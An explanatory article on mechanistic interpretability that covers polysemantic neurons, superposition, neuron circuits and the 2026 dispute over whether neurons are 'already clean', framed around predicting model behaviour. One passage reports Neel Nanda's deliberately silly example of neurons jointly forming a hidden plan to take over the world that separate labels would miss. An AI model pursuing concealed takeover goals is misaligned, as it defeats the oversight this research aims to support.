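# Why a neural network's weights do not yet tell us how it will behave: polysemantic neurons, superposition and scale

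## What it means to read a network and to predict it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Anyone who has the trained network can inspect every weight and record every intermediate value as it runs. Yet nobody can work out from a large language model's weights what it will do in situations where nobody has run it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make such predictions possible by finding out how the computation inside a network produces its behaviour. Prediction matters for safety because developers test a model on a limited set of inputs and then release it to people who will supply others.

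### The parts of a network

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

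Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Each block of the stack contains an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for one token can take in something from an earlier token. The MLP layer works on each position separately, and its units are what researchers mean by "neurons" in a transformer. If h is the stream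 before a block, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂.

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also sets, and σ is the nonlinear function. After the last block, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying the matrix an early layer uses to write to it by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it gives the direct effect of the first layer on the second, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They also point out that many neurons have to communicate through the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons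 per dimension and the later layers another 100.

If one rotates the residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before, so no coordinate of the stream has a special status. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction φ, so that the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. "Mechanism" is the broader word for whatever organisation of parts and activations produces a behaviour.

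### What counts as predicting

In machine learning, a "prediction" is usually the model's output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the scientific sense, a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. Predictive understanding of a network is prediction in the scientific sense, the ability to say what the network will do on inputs it has not been run on, using less computation than running it on all of them, and with a known error. The last two conditions exclude running the network on every input and making a lucky guess. The prediction may be about a single output, but more often it is about a rate, such as how often a model will give dangerous advice to a certain kind of user.

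The main alternative to predicting a network's behaviour from its structure is sampling, which means running the model on randomly chosen inputs and counting how often the behaviour occurs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses sampling as its benchmark. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. Somebody who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which gives 10⁻¹⁸ after roughly three million runs. Sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Such a prediction is only as good as the knowledge of the mechanism behind it. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times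 the estimate.

ARC distinguishes sampling from structural estimation by the reasoning each uses. Suppose a crude analysis of a network suggests an average output of zero, but a hundred test runs all return 1. From sampling, we would conclude that the network nearly always returns 1. An estimate based only on structure may change for just those hundred inputs, because nothing in the analysis shows that other inputs would behave the same way. This seems perverse if the samples are representative, but less so if the inputs of interest differ from those sampled.

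Predictive understanding requires more than running a model or describing one of its parts. Running the model gives the exact output for one input but doesn't tell us the output for the next. A description of a part can fit all the data and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to pick a gender for the doctor. It picks the masculine, and a certain neuron is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well. Only the first description implies that the system infers gender from profession. The two descriptions lead to different predictions for a female doctor or a male nurse, but the data include neither.

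An explanation of one past output has a similar limit. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits trace how a model arrived at one specific token. Even if such a trace is entirely right about that token, it takes further evidence to show that the same circuit is at work when the question changes. Steering controls a model's behaviour by altering its activations along some direction, which does not require predicting that behaviour. An engineer can find a useful direction by trial and error without learning what the model will do without the intervention. Lee and colleagues report that the same intervention can succeed on some inputs and fail or cause side effects on others.

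### A network that can be read

Take a network with one input, two neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network has two input weights, +1 and −1, and two output weights, both +1. If x is zero or positive, the neuron with input weight +1 returns x, the other returns zero, and the sum is x. If x is negative, the first neuron returns zero, the other returns −x, and the sum is −x. The network therefore returns |x|, the absolute value of x, for every number. Someone who tested it on a thousand numbers would have a thousand correct values and a good guess about the rest. Someone who read the weights would know the output for every number without running the network, and could also work out the effect of an error in the weights. For example, if the output weight of the neuron with input weight −1 were 1.01, the result would be 1% too high for every negative x and exact for all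 other numbers.

This works because each activation can be described in a few words ("x, if x is positive"). The two neurons are never active together, so neither interferes with the other's contribution. Two cases cover all inputs, and adding up the parts is easy.

Very small trained networks can be nearly as easy to read. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of them, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One network with 10 weights reads two numbers in succession and reports the position of the smaller. After a rescaling that doesn't change its answers, its two neurons have input weights of +1 and −1, as in the example above. The difference between its two output scores is a function with six linear pieces, and ARC worked through them all. In two of the pieces, a pair of coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore slightly off, and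 about 1 in 13,000 inputs fall between it and the true one. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. Estimating the error rate that precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC's researchers think they "more-or-less" understand a network with 32 weights, which they analyzed by exploiting approximate symmetries. They had less success with the next network on which they spent real effort, which has 432 weights and 16 neurons and picks out the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They found roles for five of the neurons. One roughly holds the largest number up to the step before last, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. Checking every linear piece is no longer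 feasible either, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

Using what they learnt, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the ones they had built, or derive its accuracy as efficiently as sampling estimates it. They understood one way to do the task, but not fully how the trained network does it. ARC's standard is strict, and this partial account would look better under a looser one. Even so, these difficulties already appear in a network with a few hundred weights, and large language models have billions.

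Size only partly explains why a network's behaviour is hard to predict from its weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that estimates properties of a wide network's behaviour directly from its weights, without running the network many times. However, the algorithm is for networks with random weights. Training puts structure into a network, and an estimator cannot account for structure it has not found.

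### Complete access without understanding

Someone can have every number in a system and still not know what it will do. Suppose a machine answers questions from a table with one row per question. Anyone can open the table, but the first 5,000 rows don't help predict row 5,001, so the only way to learn what that row contains is to read it. Such a table could not exist for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts that are just 20 tokens long.

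The weights of a network are far shorter than that table, which is the main reason for hope. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares them to a compiled computer program, which is also a short description of behaviour over an enormous space of inputs. Compiled programs have lost their variable names. We can run a line such as "if v17 exceeds v3, set v40 to zero" and check that it works correctly without knowing whether it stops an insulin pump or dims a lamp. Olah likens weights to instructions and activations to variables. A weight sets how strongly one activation affects another, but this means little until we know what the two activations stand for.

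Engineers do reverse-engineer large compiled programs, as Olah says, so missing names don't rule out understanding a program. But ordinary programs mostly keep one thing in one place in memory. Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the reader must work out how to divide the network's memory before naming anything in it.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that neural networks are hard to understand because they lack a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows comparable rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to reflect the game's complexity. Lillicrap and Kording expect a network that handles the everyday world to be even harder to compress, because it has to store so much arbitrary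 detail (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them). The argument is stronger against a complete account than against a useful one, since a short description might still cover how a model retrieves its facts, even if none covers the facts themselves. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues for explaining the part that can be compressed. It aims to explain how a network generalises to data it has not seen, which the network can do only as far as it has learned structure that compresses the data.

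Human readers also need an explanation to be compact, but ARC does not require this. The explanations it looks for may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, as long as an algorithm can compute good estimates from them. The definition of predictive understanding above allows for such explanations because it covers how good the forecast is and how much computation it takes, but not who or what makes it.

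### The argument and its two conclusions

The case that the weights of a large network do not yet yield predictions rests on six premises.

1. Neurons are not clean units, because many of them respond to unrelated things.
2. Features overlap. On the hypothesis of superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be independent.
3. The weights between features overlap too, so that some of the connections one computes between known features do nothing useful for the model.
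4. The tools for finding features are incomplete: they miss some features and distort others.
5. A mechanism that researchers find on some inputs need not govern the model's behaviour on others.
6. The parts, and the situations in which they can combine, are too many to add up.

If one of these premises proved false, the others could still make a network hard to predict. For example, if neurons turned out to be much cleaner than most researchers have believed, the parts would be easier to name, but a mechanism could still fail to work on new inputs. The premises also matter more for some forecasts than for others. The number of parts is a major obstacle to predicting everything a model will do, but much less of an obstacle to a narrow prediction that depends on a few of them. The premise about new inputs is the hardest to get around, in part because, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*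 (2026) notes, no universally robust criterion exists for when an input lies outside the training distribution.

One could conclude that predicting a large network's behavior from its weights is impossible in principle, or only that nobody has done it with present methods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in an essay on interpretability that the first, stronger conclusion was the conventional wisdom for decades. Lillicrap and Kording left it open in 2019 and suggested that researchers might start looking for a proof.

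A network's weights and input together fix its output scores, and running the network derives them. The strong conclusion therefore has to be that, for large trained networks, no procedure that takes much less computation than running them gives reliable forecasts. A theorem by Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, comes closest to supporting this. A description of a program is succinct if its length becomes negligible relative to the program's as programs grow. There are far fewer short descriptions than long programs, so the share of programs with a succinct description tends to zero. But the theorem concerns programs in general, or weights in a generic setting, and training selects weights that are far from generic. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks contain a recoverable succinct algorithm. Even a network without one might be predictable by an algorithm that uses a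 long description, as ARC hopes.

The six premises describe obstacles, mostly to particular methods, so they support the weak conclusion. Barez and colleagues take this view of the limits of mechanistic analysis, calling them "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", though neither side has a proof. The field's own assessments are enough evidence for the weak conclusion. Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive: feature dictionaries, classifiers trained on activations, attention maps, and models that route their computation through concepts chosen by people. These grades are judgements from a position paper, not measurements. On prediction, two families get a "maybe" and two get a no.

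## Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that no single description covers everything that activates them. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a phrase quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Such a neuron makes the weights around it ambiguous. For example, a large positive weight connecting it to a neuron in the next layer would look the same whether the later neuron detects pets or vehicles.

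Researchers have no formal test for whether two things are related, so the number of neurons they count as polysemantic depends heavily on their judgment.

### How researchers judge a neuron

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort them by the neuron's activation and look at the top few dozen. If they all show curved lines, the neuron gets the label "curves". However, the label depends on the collection. Earlier work had found this, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

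The top examples also cover only a small part of a neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 1% of tokens that name a river, and 0.5 on half of all other tokens, for no identifiable reason. Its top examples all name rivers, but the weak activations are so common that they make up 71% of its total activation. People will notice them only if they look at the whole range of activations.

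In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automatically describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). They gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activations and asked for a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The description's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and true activations. About 1.7% of the neurons had a description that scored at least 0.7, enough to explain about half of the variance in the neuron's activations.

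This is a better test than looking at examples, because it checks the description's predictions. But the correlation depends mostly on large activations. In the example above, the description "names a river" would score 0.97 even though it leaves 71% of the neuron's total activation unexplained.

These methods all examine when a neuron is active, but researchers can also study what it does to the rest of the network. Each neuron has its own column w in the matrix W₂, and when its activation is a, it adds a·w to the residual stream. Because the column is fixed, the neuron always writes along the same line. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One of its neurons adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output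 therefore has a single function, even though its inputs mix computer security with the New Testament. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Ablation tests a neuron's effect directly. Researchers set its activation to zero, or to its average, and see which outputs change. If an output clearly changes, that is good evidence that the neuron matters for it. Seeing no change is weaker evidence that the neuron doesn't matter, because other neurons may serve the same function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

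### Why a neuron can seem to have several meanings

A neuron's examples sometimes look mixed only because the observer has not recognised what they share. Nick Cammarata, who worked on both *Zoom In* and the OpenAI study and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that this happened often. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the standard evidence for polysemanticity. In a passage reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. The Bengali fitted the pattern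 too.

The shared concept may also be too abstract to recognize from a list of objects. Another neuron in the essay responds to the feeling of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than an expensive one. Its top examples could mention kettles, headphones and shoes. Cammarata advises trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

Any list of things has something in common if we make the concept vague enough. A proposed concept should therefore exclude some inputs as well as include others, and it is more convincing if somebody states it before looking at new activations.

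Even a neuron that really does respond to two unrelated things need not be a case of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Take two unrelated features, with strengths x and y that are never negative, and two neurons with activations

n₁ = 2x + y and n₂ = x + 2y.

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. This happens because the neurons don't line up with the features, even though the layer has as many neurons as features. A later layer can recover each feature exactly: x = (2n₁ − n₂)/3 and y = (2n₂ − n₁)/3.

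Chance can also make a neuron respond to several features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) studied small networks with plenty of neurons for their features. Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the others. If training also favors keeping few neurons active, that small lead grows until that neuron alone represents the feature. Sometimes two features start with the same strongest neuron, which can then end up representing both. With n features and m neurons, the expected number of such pairs is about n²/(2m). For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight pairs, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature.

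In the network that Lecomte and colleagues analysed, training separates colliding features that drive a neuron in the same direction, because they cause errors in each other's output. If one feature drives the neuron up and the other drives it down, a ReLU at the output removes the error, and the two can go on sharing the neuron. This kind of polysemanticity does not help the layer represent more features, so a different starting point or training method might remove it without making the network worse. Removing superposition would require the layer to represent fewer features or have more neurons.

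### Cats, cars and V shapes

The neuron that responds to cats and cars is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, and researchers call it 4e:55. *Zoom In* rejected the idea that it detects something cats and cars share, because images generated to activate the neuron strongly showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Cammarata now believes they missed a common feature. He had seen the neuron's top images hundreds of times, but when he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show, he saw a V shape. A cat's pointed face has this outline, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports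 that fox faces activate it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

These examples favour the new description, because a detector of only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. But "V shape" is not a complete description either. It is less obvious that cat legs are V-shaped, and according to Head Topics, a revision of the essay on 30 October clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. To predict the neuron's activation for a round-faced cat, we would need to know how much the outline contributes and how much the fur and whiskers do, which we can't learn from the label.

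Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, although the first and last meanings look unrelated. Cammarata contrasts this with superposition. In superposition, as he describes it, a neuron groups unrelated things together because they don't interfere with one another, so knowing one of them tells us almost nothing about the others.

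If he is right, we can partly guess how a neuron will respond to a new input, because the input should activate it only if it is related to those that already do. But recognising a relation afterwards is much easier than predicting which relations a network will learn. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" could list many other things it might respond to, and "do it yourself" would probably not be near the top.

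The essay also draws evidence from a whole layer of the image model InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network of this size has to mix unrelated things in single neurons. But it doesn't entirely rule out a shortage of space in the original network. Cammarata says that architectural problems made its later layers "overflow", and a better architecture may use the same number of neurons more efficiently.

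### From 1.7% to 90%

The most widely quoted numbers in the dispute come from Cammarata's audits of language models, which he describes as preliminary. The main one covers Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. Many recent language models use a gated form of MLP layer in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u:

a = SiLU(gᵀh) × (uᵀh).

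SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is either open or nearly closed. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether the activation is positive or negative. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, called poles: it can add either w or −w to the residual stream.

In the passages that thezvi reprints, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Head Topics notes that these figures depend on the choice of thresholds. The figures also count poles, and a neuron with one job at each pole can have two jobs in all, so they don't show that 90% of neurons have one job. For example, in the kind of collision that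 survives in Lecomte and colleagues' networks, one feature drives a neuron up and an unrelated feature drives it down. That neuron would count as two clean poles.

For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The OpenAI study found 1.7% for the same model. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the difference, but much of it may come from what the two studies counted. The OpenAI figure is the share of neurons for which GPT-4 wrote a description good enough to predict activations token by token. A neuron with one clear meaning fails that test if GPT-4 describes it badly or predicts its activations badly. The new figure is the share with one main meaning, and those neurons may have lesser meanings too. Applying the 2023 test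 to the new descriptions of the same 500 neurons would show how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from an easier standard. Comparing 1.7% with 90% is worse, because those figures also come from different models and count different units. thezvi, who thinks the work is good, makes the same complaint about that comparison.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because its business is interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* puts the company's valuation in February 2026 at $1.25 billion. Goodfire has since published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They evaluate descriptions in several ways, including by simulating a neuron's activations, and compare neurons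 with random directions. The comparison matters because people can often find a theme in the top examples of almost anything. Their tests cover predictions of how neurons fire, but not of what the model will do.

### The disagreement over "one main job"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about words. Cammarata agrees that some neurons have two or three meanings, but he would count such a neuron as one unit with a few grouped meanings, because he thinks the network treats those meanings as similar.

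A stricter definition would lower the 90%. For predicting how a network will behave, the better definition is the one that leads to fewer surprises. If "do it yourself" activates a neuron labelled "iy", the label has misled us, even if the connection looks natural in retrospect.

Between them, IBTimes UK and Hindustan Times report two of Nanda's worries. One is about definitions. The other, which does not depend on the first, is that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but would find it hard to guarantee that their picture is complete. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron that represents socks. Labelling the two neurons separately, however carefully, would not reveal this.

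Shone and Dunlap give Cammarata's side some independent support, since they studied neurons' outputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to say what the neuron contributes to layers far above it. The John neuron shows why a study of outputs can find fewer mixtures than a study of inputs. It also shows how the two could be combined, since predicting when the model will favour "John" requires knowing both when the neuron is active and what it adds.

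### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also test how well neurons work as units without first deciding how many meanings each one has. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons it takes to reproduce a behaviour in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that re-express a model's activations in units meant to be easier to read. If neurons were a poor way to divide up the computation, a circuit made of neurons should need many more parts than one made of SAE features.

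Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured m again. They defined

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

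where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's average preference for the right verb. They then did the reverse and set only the circuit's units to their averages. The same ratio, which they call completeness, should now be close to 0, since otherwise the rest of the model can still do the task. For each of four sentence patterns, they chose the units on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others.

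Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. Many used the MLP layer's output, after the multiplication by W₂. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size. They also changed how they ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect by averaging over a series of steps between two contrasting inputs, and the result can be noisy. Their alternative, RelP, replaces the nonlinear operations with linear ones that match them on the given input, and needs only one backward pass. With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made the neurons about as sparse a basis as the SAE features. Tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported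 the same conclusion.

This is strong evidence that researchers dismissed neurons too early, but much weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. Two hundred polysemantic neurons could also form a small circuit for verb agreement, because the other things they respond to would not come up in short sentences about secretaries and cars. The 40 test pairs follow the same patterns as the 300 used to choose the neurons, so they don't test whether the circuit also handles agreement in a legal contract. The circuit also has far more connections than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

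Their second experiment comes closer to reading a computation. They gave the chat version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this one requires a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. An automatic search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, led the model to name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

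So the labels were good enough to predict the kind of change each intervention would cause. But the account covers only 23 of 257 neurons, chosen because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 may matter too. The descriptions also came from an automatic method that matches text to a neuron's activations, and its description of the John neuron did not mention John. The researchers say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

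### What one main job would be worth

If further work confirms the 90% figure, researchers could name most of a model's parts without training a second network to untangle them, and so avoid the errors such a network introduces. A weight between two named neurons would also be easier to interpret. This would be a large practical gain for narrow questions, such as which neurons make a model answer with a state's capital.

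It would still leave the weak activations. The word "main" in "one main job" allows for them, and thezvi's summary of the claim mentions both small offshoots and some use of low-level activations. How much they matter depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose that one neuron adds 10 units along some direction in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, while 10,000 others each add a vector of length 0.5. If those vectors point in random directions, their combined effect along the first neuron's direction will typically be about 0.8, which is small enough to ignore. But if they point even slightly towards that direction, with an average cosine of 0.01, they add up to 50, five times the first neuron's contribution. We cannot tell which case applies from labels based on strong activations.

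If 2–4% of the neurons in a 200-neuron circuit were unexplained, that would be four to eight neurons. We could ablate them to see whether they affect a familiar task, but we would not know whether one of them would become important on an input nobody has tried. Nor would we know whether two well-understood neurons would have a combined effect on that input that neither has alone.

Clean neurons would not settle the second premise either. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) says she believes that a typical well-trained transformer, at or close to full capacity, has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take up more space than superposition saved. The need to save space is also much greater in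 the residual stream, which fits Elhage and colleagues' count of about 100 neurons in earlier layers for each of the stream's dimensions. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. None of this proves that the neurons are clean, and she presents it as her current belief. But if she is right, even a neuron with only one job has to send its result through a residual stream that carries far more signals than it has dimensions.

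Evidence from 2026 makes the first premise weaker than it looked in 2023. It is now doubtful that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, at least in large language models. The claim that a neuron's label fails to cover everything the neuron does has held up better, and it matters most for predicting behaviour on new inputs.

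## How a layer holds more features than it has dimensions

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring one feature along its direction also picks up part of the others, a false signal called interference. A layer is in superposition only if each feature can still be read with a small error despite this interference, and features lost in the compression do not count as represented.

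Superposition represents features as directions, so it can occur in the residual stream as well as among neurons. It works because most features are absent from most inputs. A passage about knitting is seldom also about Icelandic law, so the directions for those two features can overlap slightly with almost no interference.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on invented data, which meant that they knew exactly what the features were. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

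h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. The network reads the feature back along the same direction, so

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ).

The term with xᵢ is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the interference. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a network gains from knowing feature i.

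How a network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If they are always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, Elhage and colleagues found that it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stores only the most important features, one per dimension, however sparse the data are.

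Two features sharing one dimension show why the ReLU matters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The layer stores h = x₁ − x₂, and the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0, which is correct. The readouts are also correct when only the second feature is present, or neither. When both are present, they cancel, so h is 0 and both readouts are wrongly 0.

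Both features are active at once with probability p², which produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored only the first feature and always output zero for the second would have an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1% it makes the error 50 times smaller. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

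Training thus balances the benefit of storing another feature against the interference it adds. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, small changes in a feature's sparsity or importance abruptly switched it from being ignored to sharing dimensions with other features, or from sharing dimensions to having its own. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt that superposition happens in these networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, and other training objectives do produce other arrangements.

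### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to work out by hand. It consists of five vectors of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. Neighbours have an overlap (dot product) of cos 72° = 0.309, and vectors two places apart have an overlap of cos 144° = −0.809. With every bias set to −0.309, which just cancels the interference between neighbours, the readouts are as follows:

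| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active alone, the network outputs 0.691 for it instead of 1, and zero for the others. When two neighbouring features are active, the network recovers both exactly. When features 1 and 3 are active, it outputs zero for both and 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent. Feature 1 contributes 1 to its own sum, feature 3 subtracts 0.809 and the bias subtracts 0.309, which leaves −0.118, and the ReLU turns this into zero. The same happens to feature 3. Feature 2 lies between the two and receives 0.309 from each, and the bias removes only half of that total.

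A trained network can correct the low reading by making all five vectors about 20% longer and adjusting the bias, but this doesn't help when features 1 and 3 occur together. Their vectors add up to 0.618 times the vector for feature 2. If feature 2 can also occur alone at a strength of 0.618, the layer holds the same two numbers in both cases, so no readout could tell them apart.

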